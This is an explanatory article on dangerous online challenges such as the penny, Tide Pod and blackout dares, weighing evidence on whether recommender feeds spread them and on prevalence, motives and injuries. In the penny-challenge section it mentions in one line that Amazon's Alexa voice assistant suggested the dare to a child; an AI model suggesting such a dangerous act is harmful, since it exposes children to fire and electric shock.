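# Dangerous online challenges and the recommender systems that spread them

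## What is a dangerous online challenge, and what is new about it?

An online challenge is a dare that spreads through videos. Someone posts a video of themselves doing a simple act, and viewers take it as an invitation to copy the act and post their own version. Many challenges are dances, jokes or fitness routines. A few, among them the penny, Tide Pod and blackout challenges, have caused fires, injuries or deaths, and bereaved parents have sued companies whose apps carried the videos. The dispute is mostly about whether recommender systems, the software that picks which videos each person sees, showed dangerous dares to children who had not looked for them, and whether some of those children were hurt as a result.

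### The act, the film and the invitation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Understanding youth participation in social media challenges* (Kobilke and Markiewitz, 2024) reviewed 66 studies and found that only 15 defined a challenge. Some features recur in those 15 definitions: users make the content, they intend others to replicate it, and it goes viral, helped by the platform and by a hashtag, caption or sound that marks each video as part of the challenge. Virality is an odd criterion, because a filmed dare is still a dare if nobody copies it. But the shared tag matters because it lets people and software find the other attempts.

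The act is usually simple, and Kobilke and Markiewitz report that young people favour challenges that need little skill and few materials. This simplicity also makes dangerous challenges easy to attempt at home with no adult around.

The invitation can be implicit. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Risky Social Media Challenges* (2026), a guide for parents, describes challenges as things people do to copy what they have seen on social media, only "sometimes" with an explicit dare to others. A clip of a teenager doing something reckless and laughing afterwards may be enough to prompt another teenager to copy it. Searching for dangerous challenges by their wording alone will therefore miss some.

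The standard example of a benign challenge is the ice bucket challenge. In 2014 people tipped iced water over their heads on camera to draw attention to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, and dared their friends to do the same or donate. It raised more than US$115 million for research, according to Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2021) in *Factors Contributing to Adolescents' and Young Adults' Participation in Web-Based Challenges*. They contrast the ice bucket challenge with the cinnamon challenge, a dare to swallow the dry spice, which can inflame the lungs and set off asthma attacks. By 2013 YouTube had more than 51,100 public clips of people taking the cinnamon challenge.

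Kobilke and Markiewitz classify the ice bucket challenge as highly dangerous, citing reports of heart failure after cold shock, while Khasawneh and colleagues use it as their nonharmful case. The disagreement mostly disappears if we separate likelihood from severity, as Kobilke and Markiewitz advise policymakers to do. The challenge rarely injures anyone, but the injuries can be grave. A dangerous challenge is one that is likely to cause serious injury, fire or death if people copy it.

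UK law sets a similar bar. The *Online Safety Act 2023* classes content as harmful to children if it encourages, promotes or gives instructions for a challenge or stunt "highly likely to result in serious injury". The ice bucket challenge falls well short of that. The Act separately lists content that encourages someone to swallow, inhale or inject a physically harmful substance. This category has no threshold for how likely serious injury must be, so it can include a dare to eat something poisonous even when that likelihood is uncertain.

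A hoax challenge is a supposed challenge that people know mainly from warnings, with little or no evidence that anyone took part. The usual example is the Blue Whale challenge. News media described it as a series of 50 tasks that were sent to teenagers and ended in suicide, but *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* notes that there is insufficient evidence that it existed. The challenge may never have happened as described, yet it was the most studied one in Kobilke and Markiewitz's review, covered by 22 of the 66 papers.

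A hoax can still attract people who hear of it. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* describes a girl who had talked about doing Blue Whale with a friend and had contacted a supposed organiser online. As far as the people who knew her were aware, she never completed any of the more dangerous tasks.

### How dares travelled before the feed

Children dared each other to do dangerous things long before they could film them. The choking game, in which young people starve the brain of oxygen for a brief high, has an unusually long written record. *Prevalence and associated harm of engagement in self-asphyxial behaviours ('choking game')* (Busse, Harrop and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a 1951 report in the British Medical Journal, *The mess trick and the fainting lark* (Howard, Leathart and colleagues). But the US public health agency CDC found no mention of it in the medical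 literature before 2000, probably because a search for "choking game" would not find a report on a "fainting lark".

That search was part of the first attempt to count deaths from the game across the United States, CDC's *Unintentional Strangulation Deaths from the "Choking Game"* (2008). Death certificates do not record the game separately, so CDC's staff used news reports, some of which they traced through two awareness websites. They identified 82 probable deaths among 6- to 19-year-olds between 1995 and 2007. "Blackout game" was already one of its names, and the secrecy that parents now associate with phones already existed. In 39 of the 42 cases reported in enough detail, the parents had not known of the game until their child died.

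CDC found three deaths or fewer in each year up to 2004, then 22 in 2005, 35 in 2006 and nine in 2007. These figures are not enough to show that online video caused the increase, even though YouTube opened in 2005. CDC pointed out that national television had featured the game and that the increase in reports might simply reflect more interest from journalists. The reports also rarely included information about the influence of friends, the media or the internet.

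Surveys give a better idea of how children learned about the game. Across the surveys that Busse and colleagues collected from North America, France and Colombia, a median of 7.4% of young people had tried it at some point, and those in a French and a Colombian survey said they had come across it mainly through friends at school. Most of those who played did so with others. But in 67 of the 70 deaths for which CDC had enough detail, the child was alone. How a dare reaches a child may matter as well as the dare itself, because a video can reach a child alone in a bedroom, whereas other people are normally present for a playground dare.

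The internet added new ways for dares to spread, and these overlapped more than they replaced each other. One of them, nomination, resembled the chain letter. *Teenagers and Playing* describes Neknominate, a drinking dare that began in Australia and spread through social networks around 2014. People filmed themselves drinking heavily, posted the video on friends' pages and nominated someone to go next. The ice bucket challenge also spread by nomination. In these chains, the sender picks the recipients by name, and everyone gets the dare from someone they know.

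Some years earlier, video sites had given children another way to learn about such games. Busse and colleagues describe an analysis of 65 YouTube videos of the choking game from 2007, showing 110 participants, nine in ten of them male and apparently aged 12 to 18. A campaigner told The Newtown Bee, a local newspaper in Connecticut, that children watched the game on YouTube or heard about it at school or summer camp. A curious child could learn the game without a friend who knew how it was done, but usually had to hear of it first and then search for it or follow a link.

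A feed can show a child a challenge that no friend shared and the child didn't search for. TikTok's For You page, the app's main screen, plays a stream of videos that the company's recommender system has selected for each user, many of them from strangers. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, calls personalised feeds "children's main pathway to harm online". Its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) found that 35% of 11- to 17-year-olds reported meeting harmful content while scrolling their feeds, compared with 1% who had searched for it, according to the British safeguarding service Our Safer Schools. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, reports from the same research that exposure through comments rose from 14% to 21%. These figures cover every kind of harmful content, including bullying and self-harm, so they don't show how many children saw dares. Children also presumably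 spend far more time scrolling than searching, which would explain some of the gap between 35% and 1%.

Dares may also spread faster now. Sennert, Schoof and colleagues (2026) report in *High-velocity trauma by social media* that their hospital in Hamburg admitted eight children aged 12 to 14 within ten days in December 2024, all hurt in the "Superman challenge", in which friends throw someone into the air for a flying pose. This fits the view, cited by Kobilke and Markiewitz from earlier work, that dares once spread slowly by word of mouth and now spread fast and in clusters. But the evidence is thin, because the medical records the doctors used covered injuries and treatment but not what the children had watched. The children were also all in one city and might have picked up the stunt from one another.

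### Hosting, search and recommendation

A video can reach a viewer in several ways, and the differences between them matter for both the evidence and the law. Suppose a teenager posts a film of a dangerous dare. The platform hosts the video when it stores the file and lets people open it. Anyone who has the link or visits the teenager's profile can watch it, but other people may never learn that it exists. The platform returns the video in a search when it lists the video among the results for words another user typed. The platform orders those results, but the user has asked for something. The platform recommends the video when it shows it to someone who didn't ask for it, because its software predicts that this person will watch.

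A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will respond to and uses those predictions to rank what the user sees. It bases the predictions on engagement, which means how long people watch a video and whether they replay, like, comment on or share it. Outside researchers can usually see only part of this data. For example, *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* describes engagement as the number of views, likes and shares, while TikTok also knows who watched to the end.

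Engagement data records what people do, but not why. A girl who watches a stunt twice because it horrifies her and a boy who watches it twice because he plans to try it produce the same data. The software can also start showing a dare to people without anyone at the company having seen or approved of it.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* makes part of the same distinction. It defines a user-to-user service as one where users may encounter what other users have uploaded, and a search service as one that is or includes a search engine. It has no separate category for recommending, but Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* includes recommender systems among the features of a service that may raise the risk to children. The distinction matters more in the United States, where Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that others provide.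 The lawsuits over challenges raise the question of whether recommending a video still counts as passing on someone else's information or is the platform's own expression.

In practice, search and recommendation overlap. Search engines also rank results, and may rank them differently for each user. Apps suggest things to search for. A boy who looks up one stunt may find more stunts in his feed the next day, and it is then hard to say whether he asked for them.

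### Three questions about cause

When a child dies after attempting a dare, three questions need separate answers. One side tends to blame the algorithm and the other replies that children have always done stupid things, but both sides treat the three questions as one.

Evidence that a person saw a challenge video before they died has to come from their phone, their account's viewing history or someone who was there. People often assume the person saw it once a death has been linked to a named challenge, but children learned the choking game from school friends, with no video involved.

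A viewing history may show that a clip appeared in a child's feed, but not whether the recommender system caused the child to see it, because that depends on what the child would have seen otherwise. Researchers use the term algorithmic amplification for the extra exposure that a video gets from a recommender system compared with a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. A girl who saw a dare on her For You page might have seen it that week anyway, because her classmates were sending it round. Conversely, a boy who got it from a classmate may have received it only because a recommender system showed it to that classmate, and nothing in his own account would reveal that.

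The deaths that CDC counted all happened before TikTok existed, so some children would clearly have attempted the act anyway. But those deaths are not evidence that any particular child would have, and we can't tell from them how many more attempts a feed produces.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 people who see a clip tries the act. If friends pass the clip to 1,000 people, probably nobody tries it, but if a feed shows it to 20 million, about 200 people do. The real difference would be smaller, since some of the 200 would have come across the dare anyway, and a friend's dare in person is probably more persuasive than a stranger's clip. Still, a feed could add many injuries even if almost everyone who sees the clip doesn't try the act.

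A regulator can use totals like these to ask whether changing the feed would reduce them. But a court hearing one family's case has to decide whether the video caused harm to a particular child, and nobody can observe what would have happened if that child hadn't seen it.

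## What happened in the penny, Tide Pod and blackout challenges?

In many of the cases linked to these three challenges, nobody thoroughly investigated what the child had watched, and the claim that a video was involved comes from a parent, a police officer or a journalist.

### The penny challenge, January 2020

The penny challenge, also called the outlet challenge, is a dare to make sparks at a wall socket with a coin. The Massachusetts state fire marshal warned the state's fire departments about it on 21 January 2020 in *Viral Teen Video Resulting in Fire Incidents* (Ostroskey, 2020). He knew of two incidents. In Holden, a mother had sent a news outlet a photograph of a scorched socket. In Westford, someone had started a fire at a high school. His department investigated the Westford fire, and he wrote that the student or students responsible would face charges. Amazon's voice assistant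 Alexa later suggested the penny challenge to a child.

CBS News' *Fire officials concerned about dangerous TikTok challenge which causes fires* describes a third incident, at Plymouth North High School. Police charged two 15-year-olds there with attempted arson and malicious damage to property. The superintendent reported no injuries and no significant damage. The Westford fire had been more disruptive because the school had to evacuate.

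There is good evidence that teenagers did these things, because fire investigators or police looked into both school incidents. The evidence that they were copying a viral video is weaker. Ostroskey and CBS News both treat the incidents as copies, but neither describes what the students had watched or how they heard of the dare. CBS News calls it a TikTok challenge, yet the alarming viewer comments it quotes come from YouTube, and nobody seems to have checked them. In one, a parent says their son cut the power to half the house.

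Copying is still the most likely explanation, because three incidents with the same odd trick in one state, reported within days of each other, are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the students could have seen the trick in a feed, gotten a clip from a friend or heard about it from a classmate. Both accounts date from the first days of the scare, so they don't show whether anyone was hurt later or what happened to the charges.

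### The Tide Pod challenge, 2017 to 2018

Tide Pods are single-use capsules of liquid laundry detergent. The challenge grew out of a joke, popular online in 2017, that the brightly coloured capsules looked good enough to eat. In early 2018 some teenagers were eating them on purpose and uploading videos of it. The association America's Poison Centers recalls that the trend caused "significant concern".

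Poison centres take calls from the public and doctors, and record each case as an exposure. The association, then called the American Association of Poison Control Centers, published counts of deliberate exposures among 13- to 19-year-olds. HuffPost (2018) reported these counts, and Vogt (2018) reported an update a week later. The figure for small children comes from a packet safety evaluation by the Rocky Mountain Poison & Drug Center (2018). The cleaning-products industry's trade body hosts the evaluation on its website.

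| Group | Period | Exposures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers, deliberate | 2016 | 39 | 0.1 |
| Teenagers, deliberate | 2017 | 53 | 0.15 |
| Teenagers, deliberate | First 15 days of 2018 | 39 | 2.6 |
| Teenagers, deliberate | First three weeks of 2018 | 86 | 4 |
| Children under six, accidental | 2017 | 10,796 | 30 |

In three weeks of January 2018, poison centres recorded 86 deliberate teenage cases, compared with about three expected at the 2017 rate. The pace was rising, with 47 of the cases coming after the first fifteen days. Gupta and Dhingra (2018), in *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends*, note that the increase coincided with a rise in videos of people eating the capsules on purpose.

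The totals don't show how many of the 86 were doing the dare, because a deliberate exposure can also be a private joke or self-harm. Most of the 92 cases in 2016 and 2017 came before the craze, so those teenagers had other reasons. Some of the January increase may reflect better reporting, because a parent or doctor who has just read about the dare is more likely to ring a poison centre. Press coverage may also have spread the dare itself. The count leaves out any teenager who spat the capsule out and told nobody.

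The totals count exposures, which don't always cause injury, and they don't show how ill anyone became. Ingestion accounted for 91% of the first 39 cases. Stephen Kaminski, the association's chief executive, warned that the detergent can cause seizures, fluid in the lungs, coma and death, but his warning isn't evidence that the 86 teenagers suffered these effects.

Small children had far more of these exposures than teenagers. In 2017 poison centres recorded about 200 accidental cases among under-sixes for every deliberate one among teenagers, and even in January 2018 the teenage rate was about a seventh of the small children's rate from the year before. Lincoln Daily News reports that centres took nearly 73,000 calls about the capsules from 2012 to 2017, almost all about children under six, many of whom had mistaken the capsules for sweets. The rate of calls about under-sixes fell by 18%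 between 2015 and 2017, after a voluntary standard called for plainer packages that are harder to open. The rate among older children and adults rose sharply over the same two years, so some of the increase at older ages began before the dare took off.

Gupta and Dhingra argue that teenagers knew the capsules would hurt them and ate them to get attention in the form of online views. This is plausible, and it explains why someone would film the act. But their article is an editorial and contains no interviews with the teenagers or records of what they had watched.

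### The choking game before TikTok

The blackout challenge is the choking game under a newer name, so any estimate of the harm it has added needs a baseline. The usual one is CDC's count of 82 probable deaths between 1995 and 2007. CDC began with 106 deaths that news reports had connected to the game and dropped 24, most of them because the reports gave no evidence of the game or because a medical examiner had left the intent undetermined. Of the 82 children, 71 were boys, and the average age was 13.

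Some of these deaths could have been suicides that grieving families preferred to see as accidents, but the ages suggest that most were not. Choking-game deaths peaked at 13 and then became rarer, whereas suicides by similar means kept rising with age up to 19. If most of the 82 deaths had been suicides, more of the victims would probably have been 17 or 18. This evidence isn't conclusive, because reporters and relatives may be more willing to attribute a death to the game when the child is 12 than when he is 18.

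Officials may also make the opposite error and record some choking-game deaths as suicides, according to researchers in an article reprinted by ArcaMax. Knowing that a child had once played the game doesn't settle whether the death was a suicide, because *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* includes a boy who had taken part in a choking challenge.

The jump in CDC's yearly figures after 2004 may partly come from how its staff found the deaths. Two awareness websites, which campaigners set up in 2005 and 2006, listed 72 of the 82 deaths. A death in 2006 was probably much more likely to be listed than one in 1998.

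CDC described two of the deaths in detail, and in both cases other children's accounts linked the death to the game. One girl had told a cousin that she had played it at school. After a boy's death, several teenagers told a counsellor that people had been playing it at local parties. CDC does not mention a video in either case.

All 82 deaths occurred before TikTok existed, but journalists have still attributed them to the online challenge. In 2026 Fox News, citing CBS, reported that about 80 children had died "from the online trend, according to the CDC".

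### Palermo, and whether the challenge was on TikTok

The name "blackout challenge" became widely known in January 2021, after a ten-year-old girl died in Palermo, Italy. News reports tied her death to a challenge on TikTok. TikTok said that it had so far found nothing on its service that might have encouraged such an act, and that it would help the authorities. Neither the reports nor the company's statement established what the girl had watched.

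TikTok's denial was firmer by October 2021, when Michael Beckerman, then its head of public policy, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had been unable to find "any evidence of a blackout challenge on TikTok at all". He added that some challenges reported in the press had turned out to be hoaxes from other platforms. *Dangerous Games* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, contrasts this testimony with searches the newspaper ran in April 2026. By slightly altering the names of known challenges, its staff found many YouTube videos of adolescents making themselves or each other pass out, and TikTok searches produced similar results. YouTube reviewed and removed 13 videos the newspaper had flagged.

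Videos of the act were around before 2021. A 2016 study that Luciano-Adams cites examined more than 400 choking-game videos on YouTube, with over 22 million views. TikTok's staff may have looked for a challenge by name in 2021 and found none, while clips of the act were on the service under other names. The 2026 searches can't establish this, because they don't show what TikTok carried in 2021 or what its feed showed anyone. But they do make it hard to treat the blackout challenge as a hoax today.

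### Who made the link, and how

The strongest evidence in any of the later cases is a recording made by the child. Bogard (2026) told the US Senate that her son Mason's phone held a video he had taken of himself trying the choking game, which leaves little doubt about what he was doing. She also testified that the algorithm had shown him the trend without his looking for it. That may well be right, but the video doesn't show how he came across the trend, which his viewing history might.

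Weaker versions of this evidence are more common. In Georgia, a boy's family said investigators had looked at his tablet and thought he might have been trying to record the challenge, according to TheBlaze, a partisan American outlet. In Bethany, Oklahoma, police themselves linked a 12-year-old's death in July 2021 to the challenge, according to TheBlaze's *12-year-old Oklahoma boy died from attempting a dangerous TikTok challenge, police say*. Officers can sometimes recognise the choking game from the scene, but they can't tell from it whether the child learned the game from TikTok.

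In other cases, people close to the child linked the death to the challenge. The parents of JackLynn Blackwell, a nine-year-old who died in Texas in February 2026, told reporters that she had tried it after watching YouTube videos. Newser's *Boy's Death Blamed on 'Blackout Challenge'* (2025) attributes the link in the death of a 12-year-old in Castleford, England, in June 2025 to a fundraising page set up by a family friend. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists coverage of lawsuits in 2022 over the deaths of two young girls, whose families blamed TikTok's "dangerous" algorithms. The mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, also sued. The complaints in these lawsuits aren't evidence that their allegations are true.

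Parents' accounts deserve weight because parents often know things that investigators don't, but they can also be unsure. Judy Rogg, whose 12-year-old son Erik died in 2010, told Luciano-Adams that two detectives had identified the choking game at the hospital. Classmates later told her that YouTube videos of the game had been circulating in his year, but she still has no evidence of where Erik learned it.

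Annie McGrath's son Griffin died in 2018, aged 13. She eventually learned that two classmates had dared him to try the challenge during a video call, and he had a crush on one of them. Even if the classmates had got the idea from a feed, their dare was what finally led him to try it.

### Two inquests

Archie Battersbee, a 12-year-old from Essex, suffered a catastrophic brain injury in 2022 and later died. His mother, Hollie Dance, suggested that an online challenge might be responsible and asked the police to check his phone. His death became one of the best-known in Britain to be linked to the "blackout challenge". The Guardian's *‘No evidence’ Archie Battersbee did TikTok blackout challenge, coroner says* (2022) reported that he had used TikTok on the day he was injured, but that the coroner's court had heard no evidence that he was taking part in the challenge.

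The coroner, Lincoln Brookes, concluded that Archie had died by accident, in a prank or experiment that went wrong. BBC News' *Archie Battersbee died in prank gone wrong* reports that a detective told the inquest police had found no images or videos of him doing online challenges. Brookes ruled out suicide. He thought Archie might have wanted to shock his mother or might have been curious, and he noted that Archie's sister had seen him do something very similar the night before, according to The Independent.

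Brookes said he couldn't rule out that the challenge had played a part, but had to decide on the evidence. People don't film, save or like most of what they watch, so a boy could see a clip in his feed and leave little trace of it on his phone. Still, the case should make us cautious about deaths that have had no inquest. This one was publicly attributed to the challenge because a parent suggested it and the child had a TikTok account, but the evidence didn't support that.

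The case of Jools Sweeney, a 14-year-old from Gloucestershire who died in April 2022, shows how little an investigation may examine. His first inquest lasted less than half an hour. On 16 July 2026, *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026) quashed the inquest's findings and ordered a new inquest. The detective who examined his phone had no training in digital forensics and saw only what an ordinary user could see. She knew of one TikTok account, and his mother, Ellen Roome, later identified two more that she believed were his. When the detective asked TikTok for data, the company refused without a court order, which she couldn't get because she wasn't investigating a serious enough offence.

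TikTok told the court that some of that data no longer exists, because it had deleted certain categories of behavioural data under its normal retention policy before it learned of the boy's death. It still has login records and lists of the videos he liked. Data that Roome obtained show about 30 logins a day, and some of the links he had opened no longer work. She takes the broken links to mean that TikTok removed the videos as inappropriate, but Warby and Williams left the question open.

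Roome suggested that her son might have been attempting the blackout challenge, but the court made no finding that he was. The judges gave several other reasons for a new inquest, including an apparently fraudulent approach to him on Instagram a week before he died and witnesses the police had never interviewed. They stressed that only some of the new lines of enquiry concern TikTok, and that nobody could yet know whether a second inquest would reach a different conclusion.

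### Have the deaths increased?

In November 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek connected the blackout challenge to the deaths of at least 20 children in 18 months. Most were under 12, according to *TikTok’s Viral ‘Blackout’ Challenge Killed at Least 20 Kids in Last 18 Months* (Houghtaling, 2022). This works out at about 13 deaths a year, fewer than the CDC found in 2005 or 2006. The two counts used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether deaths rose or fell.

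Campaigners' tallies are much larger. Luciano-Adams reports that Rogg, who runs the advocacy group Erik's Cause, has counted some 741 choking-game deaths since 2007, mostly of boys in the United States. Bogard testified that people had told her of more than 100 since her son died. Rogg's figures come from families' reports, and nobody has independently verified them. Only about 78 of the 741 deaths came after the start of 2020, so the recorded rate fell from roughly 50 a year to 12, even though TikTok was growing. Parents can take years to come forward, so the recent figure is probably too low, but the true figure would have to be about four times as high to match the earlier rate.

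Official statistics could in principle settle this, but the recent ones don't report accidental strangulation deaths. *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years* (2026), from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), breaks accidental deaths down into traffic, poisoning and drowning, and gives no figure for strangulation. *A 25‐Year Nationwide Analysis of Mortality Trends due to Intentional Self‐Harm* covers deaths by hanging, strangulation and suffocation from 1999 to 2023, but only those that officials classed as intentional. It therefore leaves out choking-game deaths that coroners correctly recorded as accidents, and includes any that they wrongly recorded as suicides, with no way to distinguish them from actual suicides.

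Older British figures show why the baseline matters. *Analysis of trends in adolescent suicides and accidental deaths* reports 540 accidental hanging deaths among boys aged 10 to 14 in England and Wales between 1972 and 2011. The average was about 13.5 a year, but the yearly count ranged from four to 27. Not all of these boys were playing a choking game. Because the count varied so much, a run of cases in the news could easily fall within the ordinary range, and a real increase of a few deaths a year could easily go unnoticed.

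Britain has begun to collect more useful data through the government's *Child death reporting form* (2026), which now includes an option for "concern about an online challenge or other social media issue". The option records a concern, not a finding, and doesn't separate challenges from other social media problems, but it prompts officials to consider such concerns for each death.

### How the three compare

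The blackout challenge is by far the most severe of the three, because it can kill a healthy child at the first attempt and the children who die are usually alone. The penny challenge could cause a serious fire or electric shock, though the incidents in Massachusetts caused scorched sockets, a school fire and an evacuation. Swallowing detergent can also be fatal, but the 2018 counts for teenagers show only that poison centres handled dozens of cases.

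The evidence linking an incident to a challenge tends to be weaker when the harm is more serious. Police in Plymouth could question the two students they charged. Poison centres knew that the teenagers had taken the detergent on purpose, but not why. In most blackout cases, the child who died was the only person who knew what they were trying to do and where the idea came from. The deaths are certain, and in a few cases, such as Mason Bogard's, what the child did is also certain. For many of the others, the link to an online challenge is a reasonable guess by people who knew the child.

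The role of recommended feeds is the least certain point in all three challenges. The Tide Pod craze peaked months before TikTok absorbed the app Musical.ly and its American users in August 2018, so TikTok's For You page can't explain it, although YouTube was already recommending videos by then. For the penny challenge, nobody reported how the students came across the dare. Parents and plaintiffs claim most directly that feeds spread the blackout challenge, and it is credible that a feed showed the dare to some of these children. But none of the accounts above is based on a published viewing history, and in the Sweeney case TikTok has deleted some of the data that might have helped.

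## How many young people take part, why, and how many are hurt?

Estimates of the share of teenagers who have tried a dangerous online challenge range from 0.3% to about a quarter. They differ mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Injuries are harder to estimate because doctors see only the people who come for treatment and don't always learn that they were attempting a challenge.

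### How many take part

The 0.3% comes from a 2021 survey that TikTok paid for. The company hired Praesidio Safeguarding, a child-protection consultancy, and Zoe Hilton, who wrote the report, says in Hwb's *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges* that Praesidio did the research "on behalf of TikTok". According to CTV News' *Teens participate in online challenges, hoaxes for views and to impress peers*, a brand consultancy surveyed 5,400 teenagers, as well as parents and teachers, in countries including the United States, Brazil, Germany and Indonesia.

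The much higher figure comes from Mancone, Celia and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial profiles and motivations for adolescent engagement in hazardous games*. They surveyed pupils at five schools in central Italy about a list of "hazardous games", which included the choking game but also jumping from hotel balconies and riding on the outside of moving cars. *Social Media Use, Influencer Status, and Outdoor Risk-Taking in Australian Adults* (2025) measured a similar behaviour, taking risks to make content, rather than participation in challenges themselves.

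| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's survey, 2021 | 5,400 people aged 13 to 17, several countries | Taking part in any online challenge | 21% |
| | | Taking part in one they considered risky or dangerous | 2% |
| | | Taking part in one they considered "really dangerous" | 0.3% |
| Mancone and colleagues, 2023 data | 1,028 pupils, mean age 17, Italy | Ever playing at least one hazardous game on a list | 24.5% |
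| | | Playing such games occasionally, sometimes or often | 14% |
| Australian survey | 509 adults | Taking risks to make social media content | 9.4% |
| | Those aged 18 to 24 | The same | 32% |

In TikTok's survey, each teenager decided what counted as dangerous. A boy who has played the choking game several times and felt fine may well not call it dangerous, so the survey would miss the teenagers who judge risk worst. The 0.3% is also only about 16 people, so a handful of teenagers who ticked the box as a joke, or who hid what they had done, could change the result a lot.

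TikTok had an obvious interest in a low number, but even 0.3% could still mean many young people. *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* puts the app's US audience at 135 million, a quarter of them aged 10 to 19. If 0.3% of those 34 million had done something really dangerous, that would be about 100,000 young people. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the survey didn't sample that population.

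Most teenagers who come across a dangerous challenge apparently don't copy it. When TikTok's survey asked teenagers to rate a recent challenge, 14% called it risky and dangerous and 3% called it very dangerous, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok Safety Study Finds Just 0.3% Of Teens Say They Participate In Dangerous Challenges* (2021). Together that is about one in six, while about one in 50 had ever taken part in a dangerous challenge.

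The Italian figure is high partly because the pupils responded to a list of named acts and didn't have to judge the danger themselves. Many of those acts also don't require filming. Although 19% of the pupils had recorded themselves or others doing something dangerous, only 5% had uploaded a recording, the study's closest measure of fully taking part in an online challenge. The schools volunteered, and the researchers left out pupils with severe behaviour problems, who would probably have reported more of these acts. The researchers don't explain why 24.5% had played a game on the list while only 14% said they played such games at least occasionally. Some pupils may have tried a game once and not counted that as playing occasionally.

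The Australian result is based on only 48 people who said they had taken risks for content. The estimated odds of doing so were 33 times as high among 18- to 24-year-olds as among people aged 55 to 64, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.6 to 806. Young adults are clearly more likely to take these risks, but the size of the difference can't be estimated precisely from so few cases.

A few per cent of teenagers have probably taken part in an online challenge that most adults would call dangerous. The share who have tried something that could easily kill them depends heavily on the act. In the surveys of the choking game that Busse and colleagues collected, a median of 7.4% of children had tried it, but many of them learned it from friends.

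### Why they do it

CTV News reports that in TikTok's survey, half of the teenagers named views, comments and likes as a top reason teenagers take part in challenges, and 46% put impressing others among their top three. Most had never done a challenge, so these answers are largely beliefs about other people's motives.

Khasawneh and colleagues recruited 471 people aged 13 to 35 to compare those who had taken part in a challenge with those who hadn't. About a third had done the cinnamon challenge, a third the ice bucket challenge and a third no challenge. The researchers set those proportions in advance, so the study gives no estimate of how common participation is. More than four in five of the people recruited were female.

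Whether people did the cinnamon challenge depended most on whether they thought others would approve. Each extra point on a seven-point approval scale multiplied the odds of having done it by 3.15 (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 5.15). If someone's chance was 20%, one more point would raise it to about 44%. Believing other people were doing it multiplied the odds by 1.78, and expecting to enjoy it or gain from it multiplied them by 1.52. People's confidence that they could do it made no clear difference, which fits the fact that most challenges are easy.

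The pattern was different for the ice bucket challenge, where positive feelings about it (odds ratio 1.94) and the belief that others were doing it (1.84) predicted taking part, but expected approval didn't. Khasawneh and colleagues think this is because nearly everyone expected approval, including those who didn't take part. They also report that approval of the cinnamon challenge mattered more to people who cared less about complying with others. But the slopes they give show the opposite, so it would be unwise to base a campaign on this finding.

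Mancone and colleagues likewise found that other people mattered most. They scored each pupil on four traits and estimated how far a rise of one standard deviation in each multiplied the odds of having played a hazardous game:

| Trait | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility to peer influence | 2.18 | 1.56 to 3.04 |
| Proneness to boredom | 1.50 | 1.13 to 2.00 |
| Impulsivity | 1.34 | 1.09 to 1.64 |
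| Self-harm tendencies | 1.03 | 0.85 to 1.25 |

Self-harm on its own correlated with playing hazardous games (r = 0.29), but it added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the other three traits. This is some evidence that such games are not, in general, a disguised form of self-harm, though they may be for some children.

These traits do not predict well who will take part. Together they explained about 11% of the variation, and the model classified 74.0% of pupils correctly. Guessing "no" for everyone would have been right slightly more often, since 75.5% of the pupils had played no hazardous game. Mancone and colleagues also sorted the pupils into five profiles, such as "High-Risk Boredom-Prone", and recommend a different kind of help for each. But the profiles cover all 1,028 pupils, including the three quarters who reported no hazardous game, so the labels describe temperament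 more than behaviour.

In both cross-sectional studies, researchers questioned each person once, after any dare had happened. Having eaten the cinnamon may lead people to remember their friends as approving. Teenagers who do dangerous stunts may also make friends who like such stunts. Seeing many challenge videos could make someone more likely both to expect approval and to take part. Neither study measured what people's feeds had shown them, so neither can separate the influence of friends from that of recommended videos.

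The videos themselves could plausibly create an impression of approval. *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* examined 125 videos about toy guns that fire water beads. Researchers collected the videos in October 2022 by searching five hashtags. Together the videos had more than 255 million views, a fifth of them from one video. Only five videos (4%) mentioned injury, while 14 mentioned trouble with the police. More than half had a cheerful tone. Fifteen (12%) showed a precaution, nearly always eye protection, and 109 (87%) showed none. The researchers didn't count explicit warnings separately, so the precautions are the nearest measure.

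These videos drew 10.2 likes, comments and shares per 100 views, against a TikTok average of 5.7. The rate was a little lower for videos that showed precautions (9.2) than for the rest (10.4), but the researchers didn't test this difference statistically. The sample was milder than its name suggests, since representatives of the toy's maker posted 27% of the videos and only 27 of the 125 showed someone shooting at people. The researchers found the videos by searching, so their results don't show which ones TikTok recommended.

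### What doctors have seen

The same researchers describe a teenage boy who lost sight in one eye when someone shot him during the Orbeez challenge. He needed surgery and got his sight back after several months. Case reports like this one show the harm a challenge can cause but don't measure how common that harm is.

Sennert and colleagues describe a cluster of eight children who came to a Hamburg hospital after the Superman challenge in December 2024. Five were girls. Two children had only bruises or grazes, five had fractures near the wrist, and one had rebroken a forearm that already contained metal nails. Three of the five with wrist fractures had broken both arms. This injury is rare in children and usually results from a milder fall.

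According to the paper's summary, all five wrist fractures needed surgery, but that includes setting a bone without an incision. Three of the children needed wires to hold the bones in place. These are still serious injuries for a stunt that lasts a second or two. The doctors couldn't know how many children in Hamburg had done the stunt and landed safely, so the cases don't give a risk per attempt.

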